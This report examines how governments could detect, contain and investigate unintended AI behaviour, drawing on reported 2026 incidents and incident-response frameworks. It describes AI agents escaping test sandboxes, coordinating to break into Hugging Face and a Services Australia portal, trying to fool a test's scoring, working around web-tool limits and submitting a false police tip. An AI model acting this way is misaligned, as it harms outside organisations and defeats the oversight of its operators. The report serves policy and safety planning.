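# How governments can organise to respond to unintended AI behaviour

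## What is unintended AI behaviour, and why would a government respond to it?

Unintended AI behaviour is significant action by an AI system that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. Researchers had seen it in laboratory tests for years before it affected outsiders in 2026. That year, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, got into the computers of companies that had no part in the tests, and took actions on government websites that nobody had asked for. Governments now have to decide which public body, if any, should deal with these events, and with what powers. The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

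In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off some of the models' usual safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used a flaw in software inside the sandbox to reach the public internet from 8 July. They searched for material that might help them pass the test and inferred that Hugging Face might hold it. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's live systems, using login credentials that users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process the company's datasets and copied four private code repositories.

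Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the company had detected and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent system and had told law enforcement, but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to the attack a day later. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, and the following week it added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other online services.

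OpenAI then investigated itself, with the security firm CrowdStrike as an adviser, and invited in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first said the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them so that they could fool it. The main published accounts of the incident come from OpenAI, the researchers it invited in, and the company that was attacked.

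Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a milder set of cases on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency. It withheld the names of the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

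The Philadelphia police said that their website about unsolved murders had received a false tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on the site and indicated that it might have information on one of the murders. The entry was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

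### Control incidents, near misses and their neighbours

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from three US agencies, defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set on the task, or the measures humans use to keep oversight. Such an incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects no one outside the organisation. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. It comes from NIST, which sets technical standards, NSA, which gathers signals intelligence, and CISA, which protects civilian infrastructure from cyberattack.

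A near miss is an occurrence that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. OpenAI's records contain what looks like a good example. On 8 May, two months before the break-in, an agent in a training run could not reach some files its task required, so it attacked the software that separated it from the internet. The attempt failed, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded by a similar route.

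The word "significant" is open to interpretation. The false murder tip was an unauthorised communication with an outside party, which is one of the agencies' listed examples, but a spam filter caught it. Whether the tip counts as significant depends on a severity scale that the agencies have left for future work.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the problem, from the cyber incidents that governments already handle, in which a computer system or the information on it is the target. One event can be both. July's break-in was an ordinary cyber incident for Hugging Face, involving stolen credentials and intruders on its servers, but a control incident for OpenAI. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves machinery it should have left alone, may cause a control incident without breaching computer security. A public body that watches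 only for intrusions would miss those cases.

Misuse differs from unintended behaviour because someone gives the instruction. Suppose a thief hides text in a web page that directs a visiting agent to send over its user's passwords. The agent's operator never wanted this, but the thief did, so the US agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is clear in principle, but the victim may be unable to tell which kind of event has occurred. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it assumed there was an attacker and was unsure only whether the attacker had tampered with a commercial model or was running an open-weight one, which anyone can download and operate. Four more days passed before anyone established that there was no attacker. Whoever receives the first report of such an event will often have to act before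 knowing whether it is misuse or unintended behaviour.

Of these terms, loss of control describes the most serious problem and has the least settled definition. Here it means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, which is close to the definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) presents the EU definition alongside a narrower official one from the International AI Safety Report, which requires AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead proposes a spectrum that ranges from "deviations", which do some harm but fall short of a national emergency, through events that are very damaging and hard, though possible,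 to contain, to human extinction.

An example of loss of control would be a model that had copied itself onto machines its developer could neither find nor switch off. The Hugging Face incident was not loss of control, because OpenAI could stop its agents throughout, although for eleven days it did not know there was anything to stop. Once it understood what the agents had done, it deactivated the research model that had done most of it. The incident would presumably rank as a deviation on Apollo's scale.

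On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI); the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order announces an "era of super intelligence". Federal agencies now use the new term, so the October definitions formally refer to an "SI control incident", and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly CAISI, is now CAISSI. Despite the new name, the agencies' definition of an "SI agent" covers systems that take in information and act on their own towards a given goal, whether or not they outperform people.

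### Why companies might not be left to handle it

A developer that runs a risky test gets all the benefit but bears only part of the harm. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials because of an experiment it had no part in. Outsiders were also affected in the four cases examined in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfigured test had connected them to the open internet. In one case, SecurityWeek reported, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside parties installed it, and the model used it to get into a security company's systems. None of those affected could have negotiated safer terms beforehand, because they did not know about the tests.

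A developer that invites outside investigators in can also limit what the public learns. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They praised the company's openness and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. But OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the engagement. The investigators also acknowledged that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they took into account the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. That worry is reasonable for an organisation that depends on invitations, but a body with a legal right of entry would have less reason to share it.

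METR has called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, it wants answers to questions such as which safeguards were active, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Almost all the evidence on these questions is in the developer's own records.

Even a candid company can disclose only what it has found. One of Anthropic's four cases dated from January 2026 but came to light only in August, because the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests with internet access. Staff discovered the gap while assembling material for METR.

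The last argument for a government response is that governments can have powers that companies lack. For several days in July, Hugging Face held the traces of the attack and OpenAI held the logs that explained it, but neither knew about the other's records. Hugging Face had no right to demand that every large developer check its records, though a legislature could give a public authority that power. OpenAI co-operated as soon as it understood what had happened. If an operator refused to co-operate or could not be identified, somebody might have to make a hosting company preserve evidence or cut off a machine. A company could ask for this, but only a state could order it, and it would need another state's help if the host or machine were abroad.

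### The case that existing arrangements suffice

The UK government has decided to act, but it has also supplied much of the case against doing so. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to the UK Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) pointed out that all of the summer's incidents arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced and sometimes in badly configured environments. Narayan wrote that comprehensive monitoring and security measures already recommended by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would "almost certainly" have prevented them. If that is right, the remedy is for companies to follow existing advice, and a new public body would repeat that advice at great expense.

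The companies have also done a lot voluntarily. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no further case as serious as the original four. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automatic monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, then alerts a human. OpenAI has promised stronger isolation, closer monitoring and a central incident-response process. Hugging Face contained the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Police forces and cyber agencies already deal with break-ins, and the US agencies explicitly built their October practices on existing cybersecurity standards, which suggests they see more need to adapt the current system than to replace it.

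This case is strong on prevention but weaker on what happens when prevention fails, as OpenAI's own timeline shows. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the agents under test, and the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. On 5 July a second alarm led responders to evidence that someone or something had taken over an internal server. OpenAI took that server offline, added protections and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents were on the open internet the next day. OpenAI had procedures and competent people, but its staff made the wrong judgement about whether to stop their own organisation's work.

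Putting the state in charge does not solve this problem by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had the same access to the NCSC's advice as anyone else. It ran a hacking exercise on Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

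Narayan concluded that government needs some capacity of its own. The UK has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build an incident-response capability for AI agents. Narayan did not say how the money will be split between them or which organisation will run the second.

### Four kinds of public body

"Government should respond" can mean several different jobs. Four kinds of public body recur in the proposals, and each would have a role in responding to the Hugging Face incident.

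| Body | Its job | When it acts | Its part in a case like Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Tests AI systems and reports on their abilities and behaviour | Mostly before release | Measure the models' hacking skill and try to break the sandbox |
| Regulator | Sets or enforces binding rules, often by licence, inspection and penalty | Continuously | Require proper isolation and penalise a developer that neglects it |
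| Response body | Takes charge once someone reports an incident | From the first report until the danger is over | Match Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's logs, organise containment and warn the other four services |
| Accident investigator | Establishes causes and makes recommendations, without assigning legal blame | Usually after containment | Find out why two alarms did not end the tests |

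Different bodies do most of these jobs in aviation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and can penalise airlines, while the National Transportation Safety Board works out why planes crash and has no power to punish anyone. AI has no such settled division. AISI is an evaluator without regulatory powers, but when one of its own tests went wrong in the summer, it was also the operator and carried out the investigation.

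## What would the body have to do during an incident?

Responding to an incident involves seven jobs: detecting it, judging how serious it is, taking charge, containing it, keeping the evidence, restoring normal service and learning from what happened. The developer will do much of this, and a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power) may do some of it. The government is left with whatever they cannot or will not do. Computer-security teams have followed similar steps for years, although real incidents rarely follow that order.

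The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover most of this work. The agencies divide them into five stages.

| Stage | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and procedures ready |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check that the monitors work and are secure |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; reduce and shut down unwanted activity |
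| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

To prepare for incidents, the agencies advise organisations that train, test or deploy agents to, among other things, give each agent only the access its task requires and route any network traffic it needs through a monitored gateway. Security staff should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. The government first appears in the ninth practice, as the recipient of a notification.

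### Detecting an incident and judging its severity

A developer is usually best placed to notice an incident first because it holds the logs of what its agents did, but people may not be reading those logs. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, because there is too much data for people to sift. The agencies' guidance cautions against this reliance.

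A cloud provider might notice the same incident as a strange pattern of payments or traffic, and a victim would notice a break-in, but neither would necessarily know that an AI agent was responsible. The US agencies want developers to give affected outsiders a way to report incidents, but a victim can use it only if it knows whose agents were involved, and Hugging Face did not. A public body could take the report anyway and ask all the large developers at once whether the agents were theirs.

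*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, covers detection, escalation and containment. It found that detection depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited independent checking. Both methods can miss problems, because a model may behave differently under test than in use, and others can modify an open model and run it unmonitored. Experts also disagree about which abilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs matter most.

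The RAND team recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommended standard benchmarks, government tracking of computing resources, and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Over a year later, the US agencies partly met the first recommendation by defining a control incident, but that category is much broader than loss of control, and the definition is not binding.

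Once an incident has been noticed, someone has to decide how bad it is. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and companies' published safety frameworks differed on escalation. Without a threshold, the decision falls to whoever is on duty. OpenAI's on-call staff may have followed their procedures when they advised in June that the test need not stop. The US agencies now ask organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores in advance.

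In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines on generative AI emergencies that set out a common scale, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes how the guidelines apply the four phases that China already uses for natural disasters and epidemics: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. But the paper also notes that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. A scale built for those harms may be a poor measure of how serious an incident is when an AI agent has started operating on somebody else's computers.

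A response body would have to rate an incident's severity provisionally within hours, with little evidence, and revise the rating as more came in. It would have reason to start high, at least while the cause was unknown, because rating an incident too high might stop a harmless test for a day, while rating it too low could let the agents continue for another week. But if it started high too often, companies would be slower to call it. Severity also affects how soon a developer must report an incident. The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

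### Taking charge

The person in charge decides what happens next, keeps one record of what everybody knows, and settles arguments about who should act. In a company, this person should be senior. According to Johnson, the US agencies want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks.

No executive has that authority over other companies, and an incident like July's involves a developer, a victim, several online services and possibly a cloud provider. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, still lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work. The think tank CNAS (2025) named incident response as one of three capacities that Washington needs, and found that the White House's AI Action Plan left questions open about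 which authorities would apply.

Those questions were still open in November 2026. CISA would normally be the link to the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, but *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the task force does not include it. Experts warned that the group could struggle to work with those operators as a result. CISA has been preparing separately. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes guidance telling the agency's staff what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and CISA's own ability to respond. Writing this guidance in advance takes little effort and saves time during an incident.

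The lead agency's officials would have to direct engineers who understand the system far better than they do, and whose employer may be to blame for the incident. The officials would need enough expertise to recognise a bad answer.

### Containing it

The developer can stop its own agents and withdraw their access to tools and accounts. A cloud provider can isolate machines it rents out. The government would have to tell each of them what the others have found, make sure nobody has been left out of the response, and contact other governments when the machines are abroad. Whether the government should be able to order a shutdown is a separate legal question.

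All of this goes faster if people have decided beforehand what they would switch off. Robert Saul, who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with incidents, recommends drawing up a decision tree for each AI system. Saul (2026) says the organisation should know what it can isolate "without breaking production" and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. The US agencies ask for a written policy that matches responses to particular scenarios, and for infrastructure that can carry out those responses automatically. The RAND team wants containment measures to be rapid and flexible, but warns that firewalls and other ordinary security tools may not be enough. It adds that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

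*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers what containment would involve, but only for events in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher argues that planning a response is useless where recovery is impossible, so the only useful work on those scenarios is to make recovery possible in advance, even if it would still be very costly, for example by giving people a physical means of shutting down energy infrastructure quickly.

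The framework divides the very harmful scenarios into two types. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. In an accidental one, people lose control because they depend on AI systems or because of how those systems interact, for example when many agents react to one another faster than anyone can follow. Accidental incidents call for circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. Adversarial incidents call for escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

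Apollo Research's playbook (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades incidents by severity and persistence. Gruetzemacher builds on it but defines three classes of incident by how much infrastructure the response would disrupt.

| Class | Disruption | Response to an accidental incident | Response to an adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points at which a human must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools used as a countermeasure |
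| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by a regulator, division of the national network, emergency controls on computing | Partial or full network shutdown, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, disconnection across borders | Shutdown of power and production, with catastrophic damage accepted to prevent something worse |

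July's break-in was strictly below the scale, and Class 0 at most, because OpenAI could still stop its agents. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to fall just above Class 0. An incident that spread beyond a single data centre would probably involve many agents or many copies of a system, so responders might have to go almost directly from isolating a building to restricting a network.

The framework is most useful for showing how much harm the severe options would do. Class 2 measures would interrupt food, water and medical supplies, probably for billions of people. Gruetzemacher reserves them for the imminent disempowerment of humanity and requires both the highest political authorisation and extremely strong evidence that the threat is real. He concedes in a footnote that such evidence may not arrive quickly, which is a serious difficulty because waiting is most dangerous in Class 2 cases.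 An automatic trigger would avoid the wait, but a false alarm could then cause a catastrophe by itself, and Gruetzemacher generally advises against one.

Much lower down the scale, responders also need to know whether an incident is accidental or adversarial before they can choose between a quick reset and steps they must keep in place, but the framework doesn't cover detection or verification. The Hugging Face agents would be hard to classify even with hindsight. They exchanged messages and joined an attack in large numbers, which looks like the runaway coordination that Gruetzemacher counts as accidental, but they also broke through restrictions on purpose. A cautious response body would treat a doubtful case as adversarial until it knew otherwise.

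Containment also has to last long enough for responders to remove the cause, a step Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation. If they restore networks while the AI system is intact, they face the same threat again. After an accident, neutralisation might only require disabling the mechanism that let the agents coordinate. An adversarial system could be far harder to remove, and replacing the affected hardware may be the only way to be nearly certain it is gone. One proposal, from RAND's Michael Vermeer, is to use another AI system to find and remove the rogue one, but Gruetzemacher points out that the second system would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target.

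Spare power capacity and secure supplies of food and medicine would reduce the damage containment causes. Officials would then be more willing to authorise containment in time, and Gruetzemacher adds that an AI system might be less likely to attempt a takeover.

### Evidence, restart and lessons

Containment can destroy evidence. Wiping a machine ends an intrusion quickly but also erases the record of what the intruder did. Isolating the machine and copying its contents takes longer, but it stops the intrusion and preserves the record. The developer, the cloud provider and the victim will each hold part of that record, so a government body should tell all of them early to keep it. Developers have a particular conflict of interest because the logs may show that their own staff ignored a warning.

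Restarting deserves as much care as stopping. In July OpenAI resumed its tests with new protections, and the agents were on the open internet a day later. The agencies address this mistake in their seventh practice, which asks organisations to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. The weakness is that the organisation that wants to restart also decides whether it has done enough. An outside check might have caught the problem, but it would have had to be a good one, because OpenAI's engineers presumably believed the new protections would work. Where a restart is unavoidable, Gruetzemacher suggests first bringing systems back in a limited "safe mode" while people run diagnostics.

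A response body should keep the incident open after the agents have stopped. It should make sure everyone affected knows, including people who, like the Philadelphia police, have not noticed anything wrong. It should then compare its decisions with the record, as the Chinese guidelines ask providers to do, and give the evidence to whoever will investigate the causes. NIST's workshop summary lists collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents as unfinished work, so an investigator might currently have to start by finding out what each company kept.

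### Who decides, and how fast?

RAND, Gruetzemacher and the US agencies were planning for events of different sizes, and they put the main decisions in different hands.

| Source | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Developers, using escalation protocols they have rehearsed; governments help set criteria and may require reports | Containment should be rapid, but there is no agreed threshold for an emergency |
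| Gruetzemacher | Automatic mechanisms in most accidental incidents; progressively higher officials in adversarial ones | Immediately if automatic; otherwise once officials have authorised each step |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | The organisation running the agents, with executives deciding on pauses and restarts | Blocking should be rapid; restarting waits until containment has been verified |

They agree that a human committee is too slow for the first few minutes. Automatic controls should stop an agent that crosses a known limit, and people can decide later whether to let it continue. This is sensible for a test run, where an interruption does little harm. It is less attractive for an AI system helping to run a hospital, where stopping the system on a false alarm could hurt somebody.

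A response body would do most of its work on incidents that have spread to several companies but do not justify intervening in critical infrastructure. July's break-in was one of these, and so were the Claude cases that affected outsiders. Such incidents fall in a gap between the US practices, which deal with an organisation that finds a problem in its own systems, and Gruetzemacher's higher classes, which deal with threats to a whole country or more. Somani and colleagues recommend better coordination between developers, government departments and state-backed AI institutes, but this does not settle who makes the decision when the participants disagree.

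### Preparing for events nobody can predict

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) described government preparedness for AI emergencies before any had occurred. They defined it as the ability to detect and prepare for urgent AI-related threats to national security, and examined the US government using three scenarios, one of which was loss of control. They modelled the idea on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare without knowing exactly what will happen or when.

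Warning indicators are one way to do this. Officials or companies choose an observation in advance and agree what they will do if they see it, so nobody has to forecast a date. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework of this kind, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should add protections and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

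Developers set such thresholds at different levels, and outsiders cannot reliably tell when a model has crossed one. The thresholds also mostly measure what a model can do, whereas a response body needs to know what agents are doing. Near misses may be better indicators of this. After the failed escape at OpenAI in May, a rule requiring an outside review after a second attempt of the same kind would have given somebody six weeks to act before the agents under test reached the internet.

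Indicators work only for dangers that someone has thought of. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should spend less effort on ranking threats by likelihood and more on working out what they would need to be able to do across many different crises. For example, the UK's national risk register had an influenza pandemic at the top from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which excludes much of what worries people about advanced AI.

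Their method starts with four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. For each threat, they choose three yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether the harm is intended, and find a scenario for each of the eight combinations. This is meant to keep the scenarios varied. When the US Federal Emergency Management Agency drew up 15 scenarios for national planning, 12 involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also skewed towards terrorism.

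The next step is to match scenarios with government capabilities. Each capability combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with "compute". For each scenario, a rater decides whether the capability applies, whether the government could deploy it in time, and whether it is indispensable. The rater then scores its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different rules to the same scores. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in every scenario where it applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects. Under a stricter rule, it counts only where it scores 3 for effectiveness, which means it would change the outcome of the crisis.

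In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came out near the top under every rule except the strict one. Mobilising institutions met the strict rule in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in deployment met it in 32%. So coordination nearly always helps but seldom decides the outcome, and a body that could convene meetings but could not get anything switched off would lack the more decisive capability. Loss-of-control scenarios were also unusually demanding. Some needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated, with no substitute for any of them, and governments had fewer existing arrangements to draw on than they had for biological or cyber attacks.

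These figures are illustrations and should not be used to set budgets. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of recruiting a panel of experts. They say they are not strongly committed to the specific ranking. The method is more persuasive than the numbers, partly because it involves practical questions, such as who would detect an unreleased model that copied itself onto rented cloud machines today, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency would need. An official can answer those questions without having a view on how likely the event is.

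Exercises show whether a response plan works. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* consisted of two exercises in which participants talked through an imagined incident. The second tested a draft playbook for collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure organisations that were adopting AI. Both dealt with cyber incidents involving AI-enabled systems, a category that excludes many control incidents. RAND's *Day After AGI* series is designed for the top level of government. It simulates a meeting of the National Security Council's principals, who must recommend a US response to a crisis in frontier AI. A response body would also need simpler exercises, such as phoning every large developer at night, without warning, to check who answers.

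### An illustration, from first alert to closure

The incident and times in this example are invented. A developer is testing an agent overnight. Without being told to, the agent starts using rented machines at two cloud providers, one abroad, and gets into a freight company's booking system. It leaves software on the rented machines that will keep running even if the test stops. The developer has not noticed. The table compares a country that has a lead agency with one that does not.

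| Hours after first alert | With a lead agency | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The domestic cloud provider notices odd activity on an account | The same |
| 1 | The provider calls the agency's 24-hour line | The provider assumes payment fraud, closes the account and wipes the machines |
| 2 | A duty officer rates the incident "serious, cause unknown", asks the provider to isolate the machines without wiping them, and asks every large developer to check its logs | Nobody outside the provider knows |
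| 5 | The developer finds a match and an executive stops the test; the logs reveal the foreign provider | The test continues |
| 6 | The agency contacts its foreign counterpart | |
| 10 | | The freight company reports a break-in to the police, who tell the cyber agency; both look for a criminal |
| 17 | The foreign provider isolates its machines, which completes containment | |
| 24 | The freight company has the full facts and is changing its passwords | |
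| 96 | | The developer finds the activity in its own logs and stops the test |
| 120 | | After a day of discussion about whose job it is, the cyber agency contacts its foreign counterpart |
| 131 | | The foreign provider isolates its machines |
| 168 | An outside engineer approves the new controls and the developer resumes its other tests | The developer resumes its tests after its own review |
| 720 | The agency closes the incident and passes the evidence to an investigator | The police file is still open |

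Containment takes 17 hours in the country with a lead agency and 131 in the country without one. Of the 114 extra hours, 91 pass before anyone connects the activity to the developer. A delay that long is plausible, because four days passed between Hugging Face's public disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. Working out who should ask the foreign government for help takes another 23 hours. The country without a lead agency also loses the data on the first set of machines, because nobody told the provider to preserve it.

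A lead agency does not shorten the 11 hours that the foreign provider takes to act. The faster timeline also assumes that developers answer a request in the middle of the night and search all the right records, which Anthropic at first failed to do.

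## How would the government learn that something had gone wrong?

The lead agency in the invented example heard about the incident within an hour because a cloud provider noticed something odd and called a 24-hour line. In a real Australian case, where the victim was a government agency, the news took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and for 83 of those days nobody had told the government anything.

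### The Services Australia breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

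| Delay | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 19 June: the agent enters the portal | By 12 August: OpenAI's security team records the breach | Up to 54 days |
| Notification | By 12 August | 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| Routing | 10 September | About 19 September: the prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies find out | 9 days |

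OpenAI discovered the breach by reviewing records of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia itself apparently never noticed the intrusion, although its security operations centre works around the clock. Without OpenAI's search, the breach might never have been discovered.

OpenAI then took four weeks to tell the victim. It sent an email at 2.42am to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. OpenAI explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, listed what the model had read, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it presented all this as a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher would when reporting a bug.

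Services Australia treated it as one. Its staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep of the inbox on a Friday afternoon. They started checking the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute were among those who were not told until nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and that the way it did so was also unacceptable. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

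The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* examined the roles of both OpenAI and the government. It found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that Australia's procedures worked well for malicious cyber activity but were not designed to recognise an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the incident was something new, so they were slow to consider its implications beyond one faulty website.

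As far as investigators could tell in September, the agent had not reached any personal information, so the delay probably did little harm. It would have mattered far more if the agent had left software running on the server or had been moving on to other agencies' systems. Routing was the shortest of the three delays, but the only one the government could have removed on its own.

### What a reporting system has to settle

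*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines how nine US industries collect incident reports: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It concludes that anyone setting up a reporting system has to make choices along seven dimensions.

| Dimension | The choice | Options |
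|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | What the reports are for | Learning how to prevent repeats; holding somebody accountable |
| Actors | Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, other outsiders, employees, companies, governments |
| Type of incident | What kind of harm counts | Safety, security, rights |
| Level of risk | How close to harm an event must come | Hazard (a flaw), situation (a flaw exposed to the outside world), near miss, actual harm |
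| Enforcement | Whether anyone has to report | Voluntary; required by law |
| Anonymity | Who knows the reporter's identity | Everyone involved; only the recipient; nobody |
| Action afterwards | What the recipient does with a report | Share it, publish it, audit the company, take regulatory action |

Most of these choices depend on whether the goal is learning or accountability. People are more willing to report their own mistakes if nobody will punish them, which helps with learning but makes accountability difficult. Systems that pursue both goals are therefore rare, and Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both might need to build separate systems.

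Neither goal quite matches what a response body needs, which is a few facts immediately so that it can organise containment. It can wait weeks for an explanation of the causes. Wei and Heim left out systems that exist mainly for emergencies, because those need a very different design. But they think phased reporting may suit serious AI incidents, and it would allow a response body to get the urgent facts first. The company gives notice soon after it discovers the incident, then adds details and the results of its investigation later.

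### Evidence from other industries

Legal duties to report usually cover serious harm, such as a death or a plane crash. They can change behaviour as well as supply information. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to tell state attorneys general about data breaches reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Companies may have become more careful because they knew they would have to report any breach.

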